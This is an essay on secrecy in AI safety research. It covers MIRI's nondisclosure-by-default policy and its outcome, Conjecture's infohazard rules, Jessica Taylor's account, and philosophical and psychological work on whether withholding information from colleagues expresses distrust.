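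The evidence for freer thinking is weak but not worthless. It consists of reports from people who had chosen to work this way, with no comparison group. *MIRI's 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) also offers another possible explanation. It observes that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributes much of their energy to their novelty and short duration. An open retreat might have had the same effect. However, in the discussion under Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), David Manheim wrote that biosecurity researchers also have to separate what they think about from what they discuss, and that this is a real burden.

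### What MIRI expected to lose, and what it still published

MIRI conceded that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they arose, and it would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside researchers. Donors would have less evidence to judge it by. Keeping secrets would also cause practical and social difficulties. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, but it expected to face the other drawbacks in full. It had not adopted the policy earlier because it had depended more on outreach and new funding at the time.

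Soares also accepted that the policy would hurt collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and that someone might waste effort finding the same results independently. In the discussion that Bensinger started, a student planning a dissertation in a related area said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights without knowing it, though he understood the reasons for the policy. Donald Hobson was concerned about people who might join the field in five years and would normally prepare by reading MIRI's publications. He suggested posting even rough notes once someone understood a subject well enough to be confident that the notes were safe.

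The policy had exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, he and the organisation agreed that his research would be public by default, because he thought the work depended on collaboration with the wider field. Soares thought that if everyone involved in a project believed it should obviously be public, they could publish it without a formal process. MIRI (2019) listed several public papers from that year, including one by Hubinger and others on how a trained AI system might come to pursue goals of its own. In 2020 it highlighted Scott Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be wrong. But it cautioned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

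At first the secrecy did not stop MIRI from growing. At the end of 2019 it reported that donor support had helped it double its research team in two years, and it expected to have 20 researchers by February. The new policy covered only about half of that period, and MIRI already had a reputation and supporters. An unknown group that announced the same policy would probably have had more trouble growing.

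### What became of the research

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful if only because others would learn from its consequences. The first signs were mixed. In 2019 Soares told MIRI's donors that progress had been slower than expected, but that he felt less confused every week and expected exciting results reasonably soon.

A year later, MIRI announced that the programme had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had enough hope in it to continue making it their main work, partly because they thought it was moving too slowly to be finished before someone built human-level AI. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. In MIRI's 2020 account, Soares said he did not know whether the researchers had done the work badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was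 wrong.

The failure may have been due to secrecy, or simply to the difficulty of the problem. Kantrowitz had predicted that secrecy would do the most damage in projects that attempt a large advance, as this one did. An outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory in the first year and saved MIRI the next two. But MIRI had itself called the programme "blue sky" research in 2018, and such programmes often fail even when the research is public.

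MIRI's more open research also ended. Its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and had published a good deal, left the organisation in mid-2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. They also thought poorly of most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. By their standards, open research was failing too, for much the same reason. MIRI (2025) later said that technical research was its main focus only until about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

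The two programmes differ in what they left behind. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser (2025)*, an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations work a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Outsiders can't judge most of the secret programme. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed, so a later group could spend years repeating the same failed work. Secrecy caused this loss of knowledge, whatever caused the failure.

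Without the missing details, outsiders also cannot tell how much secrecy contributed to the failure or whether it prevented any harm. The programme may have had little to protect if it never produced a powerful idea, but nobody could have known that in 2018, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. It remains unclear whether silence would have delayed anyone.

### Whether anything could count as a hazard

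One objection to MIRI's reasoning is that it could justify hiding almost anything. Soares wrote that many insights close to alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that an idea will have no harmful consequences in ten years. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that one earlier result was safe before releasing it, though it was a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and contained no practical engineering.

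Bostrom's concept of an information hazard is broad enough to include learning how a film ends, and he concluded that such hazards are "ubiquitous". If every result carries some hazard, a researcher who wants to withhold one can always find a respectable reason. Bostrom called this danger a norm hazard, because people who allow themselves convenient exceptions to the norms of seeking and reporting the truth may weaken those norms. He thought this was perhaps the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry.

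Defenders of restriction can answer with Bostrom's own view that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its costs and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He also noted that policies of restriction have often served special interests. Some defenders also narrow the term "information hazard", which Conjecture called "underspecified", to a single kind of harm.

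A better reply is to apply tests that some results will fail. Lewis and colleagues held that information is highly hazardous only if it adds substantially to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. If a project needs several pieces of knowledge, one piece matters less while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. The danger also depends on who might misuse the result, since information that is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state can be useless to a lone terrorist who lacks the equipment. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, researchers can share something easy to discover, because those people probably know it already. Publishing it could be risky if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, because they may be unable to discover it themselves.

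These questions have different answers in different cases. For the botulinum toxin, Lewis and colleagues thought the worst likely outcome was a new terror weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale. They thought the benefits of faster testing might well justify at least limited disclosure. They compared this with an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. The virus is related to smallpox, so the worst outcome was a smallpox that vaccines could not stop. The experiment also supplied a much larger share of what an attacker would need to know. They concluded that publishing such a result requires a stronger case.

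The reply works less well for MIRI. A biologist can say what a toxin does, who might want it and what else they would need. MIRI feared that an abstract idea would lead to other ideas, and those to more powerful AI, but it could not name the steps. Its defenders can say that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, and Lewis and colleagues would generally agree. But waiting is only worthwhile if someone uses the time to find out whether the danger is real, and the argument for waiting gets weaker each year they look and find nothing.

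## The view that secrecy between colleagues expresses distrust

Suppose the researcher with the worrying experiment decides not to ask the man at the next desk about it. Six months later he learns by accident that she discussed it with three others in the group. Her decision may have been sound, since the result may be dangerous and four people are more likely to let a secret slip than three. He still wants to know why she left him out, and the most natural answer is that she trusted the other three but not him.

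On this view, colleagues depend on one another in ways that strangers don't, so withholding information from a colleague can express distrust even when withholding it from a stranger would not. Someone who holds this view can still accept that not every secret is an insult. Few people mind, for example, that their bank won't show them other customers' accounts.

### Why exclusion can feel like betrayal

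As a first approximation, Baier described trust as accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting her to wish you ill. People take that risk because they can't create or look after most of what they value on their own, and anyone close enough to help with a thing is also close enough to damage it. Baier's examples of what people value range from health and reputation to conversation and chamber music. Similarly, a scientist who shows a colleague an unfinished proof so that he can find the gap also gives him the chance to publish it first.

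Baier analysed trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable partly in another's care. A researcher who tells a colleague a dangerous result therefore entrusts him with the safety of the people it could hurt. If she tells three colleagues but not a fourth, she has withheld that trust from the fourth, however warmly she feels about him, and he isn't being oversensitive when he notices.

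He had made himself vulnerable too, by telling her about his own unfinished work and planning his year assuming he knew what the group had found. Baier thought that people notice trust much as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted, so the colleague may not have realised how much he was counting on her until he learned that she had kept something from him. He feels betrayed, and not just disappointed, because he thought she kept him informed out of good will.

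A need-to-know rule can worsen distrust, because people who are never given secrets cannot show that they keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who monitor and constrain others, without letting them show that they are trustworthy, may rely on them but do not trust them. An organisation that prevents leaks by withholding secrets from its staff relies on them in roughly this way.

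### Which commitment it seems to break

Katherine Hawley disagreed with Baier about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that it is the other person's commitment, whatever their motives. In the definitions D'Cruz quotes from her, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to keep that commitment. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to keep it.

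Under this definition, the excluded man has a good argument. If everyone who joins his group promises to keep its secrets, he is committed to keeping them. A leader who withholds a result from him in case he passes it on believes he has this commitment but does not rely on him to meet it, which is what Hawley means by distrust. The leader can keep the same result from a stranger on a train without distrusting him, because the stranger has promised nothing, and this difference would explain why secrecy offends the people who have promised the most.

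It is harder to say what the researcher had committed herself to. Colleagues might owe each other any news that affects the other's work, a hearing before decisions that concern them, or perhaps only the truth when they ask. Few groups write this down. In a laboratory where everyone presents every result on Monday mornings, a newcomer can reasonably think that the others have committed to sharing. Conjecture's staff, by contrast, could read in the company's policy that their colleagues would keep things from them. An employee who never heard about a project might be disappointed, but he could hardly say that anyone had broken a commitment to tell him.

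A group can avoid one kind of betrayal by announcing its rules in advance. Announcing them does less to reduce distrust, because Conjecture's policy also required staff to keep secrets, yet the company still assumed that some of them would fail to do so.

Hawley also suggested a way of telling distrust from an ordinary decision not to rely on someone. A person who finds that she has wrongly distrusted another should feel remorse and apologise. Hawley didn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne, but if they surprised her with some, she would have nothing to apologise for. Suppose the researcher later learns that the man at the next desk would have kept the secret. She probably distrusted him if she then feels that she owes him an apology, and probably didn't if she feels only that his work hadn't required the information.

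He can't tell which of these she would feel, and the possibility alone is enough to hurt him. D'Cruz writes that visible distrust can insult its target in front of any witnesses. Excluding someone does this without specifying the fault. A man who knows he talks too much might not mind a doubt about his discretion. But D'Cruz also notes that distrust spreads from one subject to another more readily than trust does. Someone who turns down a friend's offer to rewire the house because the friend doesn't know his own limits will also hesitate to let him do the plumbing.

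### How much exclusion reveals

Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly exclusion suggests distrust. A leader distrusts 10 of her 100 colleagues and keeps a project from 8 of them. She also keeps it from 18 of the other 90, whom she trusts, because they are busy or work on something else. The chance that she distrusts a given colleague is 10 percent overall, but about 31 percent among the 26 she excluded and just under 3 percent among the 74 she told.

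In general, if she distrusts a share *d* of her colleagues, and excludes a share *a* of those she distrusts and a share *b* of those she trusts, the chance that she distrusts an excluded person is *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*). The result depends heavily on *b*, which is the only number the table changes.

| Share of trusted colleagues she excludes | Chance that she distrusts someone she excluded |
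|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% |

A colleague who discovers that a researcher has kept something from him has strong grounds for thinking that she distrusts him if he is almost the only person left out, but almost none if most of the building was left out too. He should also compare himself with people in a similar position. If he works at the next desk and knows the subject better than she does, she can't easily say that his work had nothing to do with it. Few trusted colleagues in that position would be left out, so she is more likely to distrust him than the total number of people left out would suggest.

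Repeated exclusion strengthens the inference. If the leader excludes him from a second project, with the same percentages and an independent decision, the chance that the leader distrusts him rises to 64 percent. Real decisions are seldom independent, since a job that kept him off one project will often keep him off the next. The result also depends on how common distrust is to begin with. In a group of friends who chose to work together, the leader might distrust only 1 percent of them, and one exclusion at the original rates would raise the chance to only about 4 percent. Exclusion probably hurts most in such a group, even though it is weaker evidence of distrust there.

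### Experiments on people left out of the loop

Psychologists have tested whether exclusion from information hurts even when the information hardly matters. In one of two experiments in *I'm Out of the Loop* (2009), by Eric Jones, Adrienne Carter-Sowell and colleagues, 75 participants first met their groups in a setting where everyone exchanged information freely. During a later group task, some of them lacked related information that the others had. Although this had little consequence for them, they felt angrier, sadder and less competent than the informed participants, and reported that their basic needs were less satisfied.

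In the other experiment, with 145 participants, the researchers led uninformed people to believe either that their group had decided to leave them out or that they had been left out by chance. Participants typically reported bad effects only when they held the group responsible. This is the best experimental support for the view, because both sets of people lacked the same kind of information but explained the lack differently. Exclusion also affected how much participants liked and trusted the other members.

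Jones's doctoral dissertation, *Why am I out of the loop?*, reported five studies, the first two of which seem to be the same experiments. It found that exclusion harmed people partly by signalling their poor standing in the group and partly by making it harder for them to contribute. People also compared themselves unfavourably with those who knew. Unintentional exclusion hurt when participants thought that somebody could have prevented it. But in one study, deliberate exclusion did less harm when participants learned that the others had constructive motives. People were evidently reacting to what they thought the silence meant, and learning of a good reason for it could change their interpretation.

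Groups formed for laboratory experiments last an hour or so, and their members have no careers at stake. In *Being ostracized versus out of the loop*, Jones, Ramsey and colleagues (2021) found that employees' experience of missing information predicted outcomes such as job satisfaction, even after accounting for ostracism (being ignored or shunned). The two were about equally important predictors. Such a survey can't establish whether the missing information or the dissatisfaction came first, since unhappy employees may be quicker to notice what they haven't been told.

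Unlike most office news, a dangerous result is also unpleasant to know. *When inclusion hurts* (McCarty, Iannone and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot and three studies in which people imagined or remembered hearing good or bad news, or were given such news before a task. Being let in on bad news could make them feel worse. Someone who hears that a colleague has found a way to speed up dangerous AI may sleep badly that night, but he might still have resented being the only one at his table not to hear.

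### Hiding that provokes hiding

An excluded colleague can withhold something in return. Organisational researchers call it "knowledge hiding" when someone deliberately conceals or withholds what a colleague has asked for. Černe, Nerstad and colleagues (2014), in *What goes around comes around*, proposed that knowledge hiding sets off a "reciprocal distrust loop", in which an employee's co-workers trust her less and hide things from her in turn, leaving her with less to build on when she needs a new idea.

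*Knowledge-hoarding is a no-win proposition* (Amble, 2014) describes a survey of 240 employees in 34 groups at two metal-industry companies. Employees who hid more knowledge were less creative. The researchers found a weaker relationship in groups with what they called a mastery climate, where people value learning and cooperation, than in groups whose members competed to outperform one another. A survey can't rule out that less creative people hide more, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 132 undergraduates. The experiment reproduced the findings and tested the distrust loop against another explanation, based on the hider's own state of mind.

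Later research also broadly links hiding knowledge to trouble at work. *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2023), a meta-analysis of 131 studies with 47,348 participants, found that hiding was related to creativity, task performance and incivility, among other things. Hiding was not correlated with sharing, so apparently an employee can share most of what she knows and still hide some of it. For example, a researcher might talk freely about everything except one experiment, so her colleagues can't use how much she shares to judge how much she hides.

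How far these results apply to dangerous research depends on why people retaliate. Matej Černe, who led the 2014 study, told Amble that employees who hide knowledge receive "such selfish behaviour in return". People who think a colleague is protecting the public, and not her own position, have much less reason to retaliate. How she withholds the information may also matter. The magazine strategy+business reported research that distinguished employees who pretend not to know, those who give wrong answers or promise to explain later, and those who give a reason, such as not being allowed to tell. A researcher who openly says that she can't discuss an experiment belongs in the last group, though her colleague has to take her word that the reason is true.

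The loop would harm her in particular. She withheld the result because she was unsure how dangerous it was, so she will need advice from people who know the field. If they have stopped telling her about their findings, she is less likely to learn that one of them has already shown that the danger isn't real.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) is the fullest first-hand account of secrecy among AI safety researchers. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before it announced its policy of nondisclosure by default.

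She wrote that around 2017, as MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, it "became very secretive about research". Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. By her account, researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that they were on one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

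Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about timing would make AI arrive sooner, a version of the fear behind MIRI's later policy. Others, she wrote, worked hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She found it hard to object to the silence because the restrictions also made people wary of discussing them.

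In the discussion that followed her post, Taylor accepted that some secrecy between co-workers could be reasonable, even about which secret projects existed. She objected that the ban on asking hid only who was working on one. She thought nobody could come close to working out a useful idea about AI from that, and anyone who tried would learn more by reading published papers. Letting researchers say that they had a secret project, without saying what it was, would in her view have protected the same ideas with fewer drawbacks. She therefore inferred that the rule served some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them. She added that no individual need have planned this, because people may simply have copied one another.

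The man at the next desk suspects that his colleague distrusts him, whereas Taylor mainly argued that the rule gave her grounds to distrust the people who made it. Jones's participants similarly came to trust their groups less. Taylor's inference has the same form as the calculation about exclusion. A rule that hides more than the danger requires is more likely if the people who wrote it had another motive, so it is some evidence of one. But people with little experience of secrecy also write clumsy rules, and a small research nonprofit that suddenly became afraid of its own ideas would be likely to do so.

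The ban on asking also prevented excluded researchers from finding out how many others were excluded. Without that number, a researcher can't tell whether she is in the top or bottom row of the table, and an anxious person will probably assume the top. But the ban kept people from learning exactly which projects their friends had left them out of, which may have spared some of them from feeling insulted.

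Taylor's account is one person's recollection, written about four years later. She also described a severe mental health crisis in October 2017, and readers disputed her explanation of it, but her description of the rules doesn't depend on who was right. The account doesn't read as a simple grudge, since she also wrote that she had done some of her best research at MIRI, that ordinary companies can also harm their employees, and that she was not sorry to have chosen MIRI over Google or a university.

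### Evidence short of proof

Even with the original numbers, the leader trusts 18 of the 26 people she excluded, so if all 26 conclude that she distrusts them, more than two-thirds are mistaken. Exclusion triples the chance that she distrusts any one of them, but she still probably trusts that person.

Hawley's definition also allows for innocent exclusion. D'Cruz questions whether believing in someone's commitment but refusing to rely on it always amounts to distrust. He imagines a financier who buys insurance against borrowers defaulting. The financier believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do so, but it sounds wrong to say that he distrusts them, perhaps because they are no threat to him. Being relied on can also be a burden, as it is for anyone who has to keep a frightening secret, and D'Cruz points out that one person may decline to rely on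 another simply for that reason. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant 2017) also argues against Hawley's account, but suggests a way to repair it.

Being wrong about this can be harmful. D'Cruz describes how distrust confirms itself, because a suspicious person reads even friendly behaviour as misleading, and someone who can't shake off unjust suspicion has less incentive to behave well. If the man at the next desk wrongly decides that the researcher distrusts him, he may become guarded and stop showing her his work. She will notice without knowing why, and may then begin to distrust him for the first time. He could avoid this by asking her how many people she left out and why, but if the secret is serious, she may not be free to answer.

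## The view that withholding need not express distrust

The three colleagues she told may have been the ones whose work depended on the experiment. She could think the man at the next desk honest, able and discreet and still not tell him, because each extra person who knows a secret, even a trustworthy one, makes a leak more likely. Conjecture based its 2022 policy on this argument and applied it to its own staff.

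### How Conjecture decided who could know

Conjecture labelled each of its projects secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project with certain loosely defined groups, such as the whole company or another alignment organisation, and a public project with anybody. The company told staff to use the private label sparingly, because it is often unclear who belongs to a loosely defined group.

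The leader of a new project decided its label with the "appointed infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who had access to every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to give a reason if he refused. To let another person in, a member spoke to the project leader and then told the rest of the group, so that anyone could object. Leahy settled disagreements. Before a secret project could become private, he and every member had to agree, so any one of them could keep it secret.

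Conjecture wrote these rules mainly to prevent accidents, and left protection against spies for later policies. It had in mind employees who share a document without realising that the editing history still contains a deleted passage, or who hear a stranger describe a related idea over coffee and want to join in. The company said that if it hired only infallible people, it would not need to separate its projects internally. Most people will admit that they are fallible, and those who do have less reason to see exclusion from a project as a judgment of their loyalty.

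### "Trust does not scale"

Conjecture summed up its reasoning in the phrase "trust does not scale". The formula behind it is *pⁿ*, the chance that *n* people all keep a secret if each independently does so with probability *p*. A leader who wants at least a 90 percent chance that nobody talks can therefore tell at most ln 0.9 / ln *p* people, rounded down.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 30 keep it | Most people she can tell |
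|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 105 |
| 99% | 74% | 10 |
| 95% | 21% | 2 |
| 90% | 4% | 1 |

A leader whose 30 employees are each 99 percent reliable can share a secret with ten of them but has to leave out the other twenty, who are just as reliable. If one of the twenty concludes that she doubts his discretion, he is wrong, because she thinks he is 99 percent likely to keep quiet.

The arithmetic supports keeping the circle small, but it doesn't show who should be in it. Suppose four people already know about the worrying experiment and each is 99 percent reliable. Telling the man at the next desk, who is just as reliable, lowers the chance that everyone keeps the secret from 96 to 95 percent. That is a small added risk if he knows the subject best and could say in ten minutes whether the danger is real.

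The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but a frightening secret puts everyone who knows it under strain at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person keeps dull secrets 99 percent of the time and frightening ones 59 percent of the time, and that one secret in ten is frightening. Average reliability is still 95 percent, but the chance that all 30 people keep a given secret is about 67 percent, compared with 21 under the formula, because the leaks are concentrated in a few bad cases. For five people the chance is 86 percent, compared with 77. Leaving out 25 people therefore still helps, but it raises the chance by about 20 percentage points rather than the 56 that the formula gives with the company's figures.

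Excluding someone can make a leak more likely if his close friends know the secret and are tempted to tell him. If five people are each 95 percent reliable, the chance that nobody leaks is 77 percent. Removing one of them raises that chance to 81 percent if nothing else changes, but lowers it to 73 percent if two of the remaining four are his close friends and their reliability falls to 90 percent. Conjecture considered, but did not commit to, forming secret projects out of people who were already used to being open with each other and adding a trusted friend who would know only the outline.

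### Rules that apply to everyone

If a leader applies a need-to-know rule to everybody, she excludes the people she trusts and the people she distrusts at the same rate. In the earlier calculation, the chance that she distrusts an excluded colleague therefore stays at 10 percent. He learns that his job doesn't require the information, but he learns nothing about her opinion of him. If she instead decides case by case, her opinion of him affects the decision, and he can reasonably try to work out what it is.

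A general rule also saves people from judging one another. An employee may be certain that her boyfriend would never repeat a secret, but Conjecture told its staff that this was the wrong question. If she tells him, everyone she works with has to consider whether he can keep a secret, and she has to consider whether their partners can. A rule against telling partners spares people these judgments, which most would rather not make.

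Some experiments support the idea that people react differently to a restriction when the person who benefits from it didn't choose it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes a game in which one player, the agent, decides how much money to give another, the principal, who receives double the amount. Before the agent decides, the principal may insist on a minimum. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who gave less said they saw this as a signal of distrust.

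Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, repeated the game with 38 agents. They also ran a version with 53 agents in which a neutral third person, who gained nothing from the gift, decided whether to set the minimum. When the principal decided, 42 percent of agents gave less with a minimum than without one, compared with 4 percent when the neutral person decided.

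This seems to show that people resent a principal's distrust, but the average gifts suggest something else. The minimum was 10 of the agent's 120 units.

| Who decided | Average gift with a minimum | Average gift without one |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| A neutral third person | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Agents gave about the same when a minimum applied, regardless of who had set it. With no minimum, they gave much more if the principal could have set one but had chosen not to. Burdin and colleagues concluded that agents were rewarding trust rather than punishing distrust.

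The players were students who met once and had no secrets to keep, so the game is only an analogy. But it suggests that a general rule requiring disclosure has a drawback its defenders tend to overlook. A researcher who is free to keep a result to herself but tells a colleague anyway shows that she trusts him, and he may trust her in return. If a rule entitles him to the result, he has no reason to be grateful.

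### How such rules fail

Need-to-know rules seldom stay uniform, because people make exceptions for colleagues they like. Suppose a rule keeps a project from 80 of a leader's colleagues, and she trusts 72 of them and distrusts 8. Over the next few months she mentions the project at lunch to 54 of those she trusts. The rule is still in force, but she now distrusts 8 of the 26 people who still don't know, or 31 percent, up from 10 percent. The share would have been the same if there had been no rule and she had chosen whom to tell.

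A leader can also follow the need-to-know rule exactly and still act on her distrust, because she usually decides who does which job. If she keeps a colleague she doubts off the project, she can truthfully say that he has no need to know about it. Her distrust is harder to see because she acted on it earlier, when she assigned the work.

Conjecture's policy openly left room for personal judgement. If a project's members all wanted to add someone, Leahy could still veto it, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information that it was a bad idea. Someone who learned that he had been kept out even though all the members wanted him could hardly attribute it to his job. The policy also gave five examples of presumed hazards, such as code that trains networks faster, but left most other cases to the project leader and the coordinator.

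Status is another difficulty. The company said that access to a secret conferred no status, but the only person who knew everything was the chief executive, so employees could easily associate knowing secrets with importance. People who feel important because of what they know also have a reason to hint at it.

People can also use a uniform secrecy rule to hide misconduct. Scher-Zagier's *Shattering the Silence* uses court filings, government documents and interviews to argue that secrecy rules in the US government conceal sexual misconduct. These rules restrict millions of federal employees in the name of national security. An employee who can't report a colleague's behaviour because of such a rule gets little comfort from the fact that it applies to everyone.

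### Sparing a colleague, and deciding early

A researcher may also withhold information from a colleague for the colleague's own sake. Conjecture expected secrecy to take an emotional toll on its staff, who were mostly young immigrants. Most of them did much of their socialising with people from work, and they often talked about projects. Someone with several secrets has to check what they are about to say against each one, which interferes with conversation and eventually with thinking.

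Knowing a secret also makes a person a suspect if it gets out. Conjecture kept a list of everyone who knew each secret and promised to dismiss anyone who leaked one deliberately, with Leahy deciding whether a leak had been deliberate. If a secret known to four people leaks, three of them may be innocent and unable to prove it. Withholding the secret from a colleague spares them that suspicion.

This reason is easy to abuse, since almost anyone who hides something from a colleague can say she was protecting him. He might have preferred to know, even if the knowledge was a burden. If she is sincere, she can ask him whether he would want to hear about frightening results, well before she has any particular result to hide. Asking that early reveals nothing, and if he says no, he has made the choice himself.

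Sometimes the secret isn't the researcher's to share. The blog post *The right answer to can you keep a secret* imagines someone being told another person's secret because he seems trustworthy. Its author would not want his own secrets passed on "even to trustworthy people". If one of the three colleagues had told the researcher about a related result in confidence, she would have no right to tell the man at the next desk, however reliable he was.

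Groups also benefit from settling the rule before anyone knows which secrets will matter. By the time a group realises that a result is dangerous, many colleagues may already have heard about it. Conjecture warned that making a public project secret could draw attention to it, so it made new projects secret from the start if they could conceivably make AI more capable. An early rule is also harder to take personally. If the group agreed in January to share experiments of a certain kind only with the people running them, nobody could have designed the rule to keep a particular colleague from a result found in June.

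Early rules cover too much, however. Conjecture preferred to restrict whole projects instead of single ideas because staff find it easier to remember one secret than a hundred. It accepted that this would restrict harmless material too. An excluded colleague may therefore have missed nothing dangerous. That makes the exclusion less insulting, though he still can't use what he missed.

### When demanding to see everything expresses distrust

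In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that demands for complete openness can make people less honest. People who know that everything they write will become public leave out what is sensitive. Employers, for example, write references too bland to be useful. The same could happen in a research group where nobody is allowed to hide anything. A researcher who has to present every result, and has one that frightens her, will be tempted to describe it vaguely. Her colleagues would be better informed if she could tell them that she was withholding something.

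The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022) developed O'Neill's argument in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He wrote that transparency "emerges from distrust", because people demand to see someone's reasons when they suspect her of bias or corruption. O'Neill had worried that experts would invent reasons for outsiders to read. Nguyen thought they might go further and make only the decisions that outsiders could follow. When members of the US Congress suspected the National Endowment for the Arts of favouritism, they complained that the plays it funded had done badly at the box office. They could check ticket sales, but judging whether a play was daring or brilliant takes expertise. An agency under such pressure may start choosing plays that sell.

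A colleague who refuses to believe that a result is dangerous until he has seen it is declining to take the word of the researcher who withheld it. She may feel as distrusted as he does, and with as much reason.

But the argument is weaker between colleagues than between experts and the public. Nguyen was mainly concerned with oversight by people who can't follow an expert's reasons, whereas a researcher's close colleagues can follow hers better than almost anyone. Nguyen also distinguished openness that lets others assess work from openness that lets them re-use it. A colleague who asks for a result so that he can build on it isn't accusing the researcher of anything. Even requests to check a result are routine in science, including between friends. The researcher also has little standing to complain, since she wants her colleague to rely on her judgement about something she won't discuss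 with him.

### Replies from people used to classified work

After Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, several readers defended secrecy between co-workers by pointing out that other institutions manage it. One wrote that MIRI's rules, as Taylor described them, would be ordinary in some government and military work. People there can't discuss certain projects even with members of their own small group, can't admit that others exist, and can't use certain pairs of harmless words together because the combination would reveal something. The reader added that much depends on how an organisation applies such rules, and didn't know how MIRI had applied them.

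Another reader thought it made no sense for MIRI's researchers to hide things from one another, since they of all people understood the danger and needed to think together. The reply was that it is a mistake to see secrecy as separating good people, who get all the secrets, from bad people, who get none. Every restriction then becomes an insult, which makes ordinary precautions socially impossible. Even trustworthy people slip occasionally, and preventing the last few slips takes enormous effort, so an organisation should limit how much each slip can reveal.

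Compartmentalization divides a project so that each group knows only its own part, which limits how much a single leak can reveal. If 30 people all know everything, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping it secret, there is a 79 percent chance that someone gives the whole secret away. If they are divided into six groups of five, each with one part, the chance of at least one leak is still 79 percent. But on average only about 1.4 of the six parts get out, and the chance that all six do is roughly 1 in 7,500. The calculation assumes that each person is equally reliable in both arrangements, so dividing the project this way need not mean trusting anyone less.

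Taylor responded to the comparison with other institutions by arguing that many mainstream organisations work against their own stated aims, and gave their handling of Covid as an example. She thought the military, in particular, often controls people in ways that go against their interests. She added that if mainstream policies were good enough, nobody would need MIRI, because other AI organisations already had them. A reader objected that poor decisions in a pandemic are weak evidence against secrecy. That seems right, but internal secrecy in armies is also weak evidence that a small research group should keep secrets from its own members. It shows that people can work under such rules, but armies don't usually depend on a junior member having an original idea about someone else's project.

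Unlike MIRI's researchers, classified workers also have official evidence that their employer trusts them, even when they are kept off a project. A government investigates people before giving them a security clearance, and only then applies the need-to-know rule to those who pass. But the clearance is itself a judgement of the employee, and the employer can withdraw it. One reader who had done classified work for an American company had the strong impression that people could lose their clearance, and in some cases their job, if they told the security office about money troubles or mental illness. Conjecture, by contrast, named two people whom staff could approach in confidence if secrecy was making them unhappy.

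None of these replies addressed Taylor's narrower complaint, that the ban on asking colleagues about their work hid only who was on a secret project. One reader suggested that some researchers may have found general silence easier than constantly working out what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the policy had been compulsory. A year later Conjecture adopted a policy close to the alternative she had proposed, which generally let staff tell one another that they were working on a secret project, but nothing else about it.

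## Conditions under which a restriction is worth its cost

Taylor accepted that some secrecy at MIRI might be reasonable but objected to a rule that hid more than it needed to. This is close to a middle position in the wider dispute. Researchers who hold that position share results by default but accept restrictions that meet stated conditions and go no further than those conditions require. They have yet to agree on the conditions.

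### Who has to justify what

In *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1982) defined keeping a secret from someone as intentionally preventing that person from getting information or evidence of it. This covers both a researcher who locks up her notes and one who changes the subject to avoid discussing them. Bok considered neither wrong in itself, and held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Kirkus Reviews reported that she found secrecy too ambiguous for any single criterion, since it protects some people's liberty and impairs that of others.

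Bok relied on two presumptions. The first, equality, is that whatever control over secrecy is legitimate for some people should be legitimate for everyone, unless there are special considerations. The second is that individuals should have partial control over what they reveal about personal matters.

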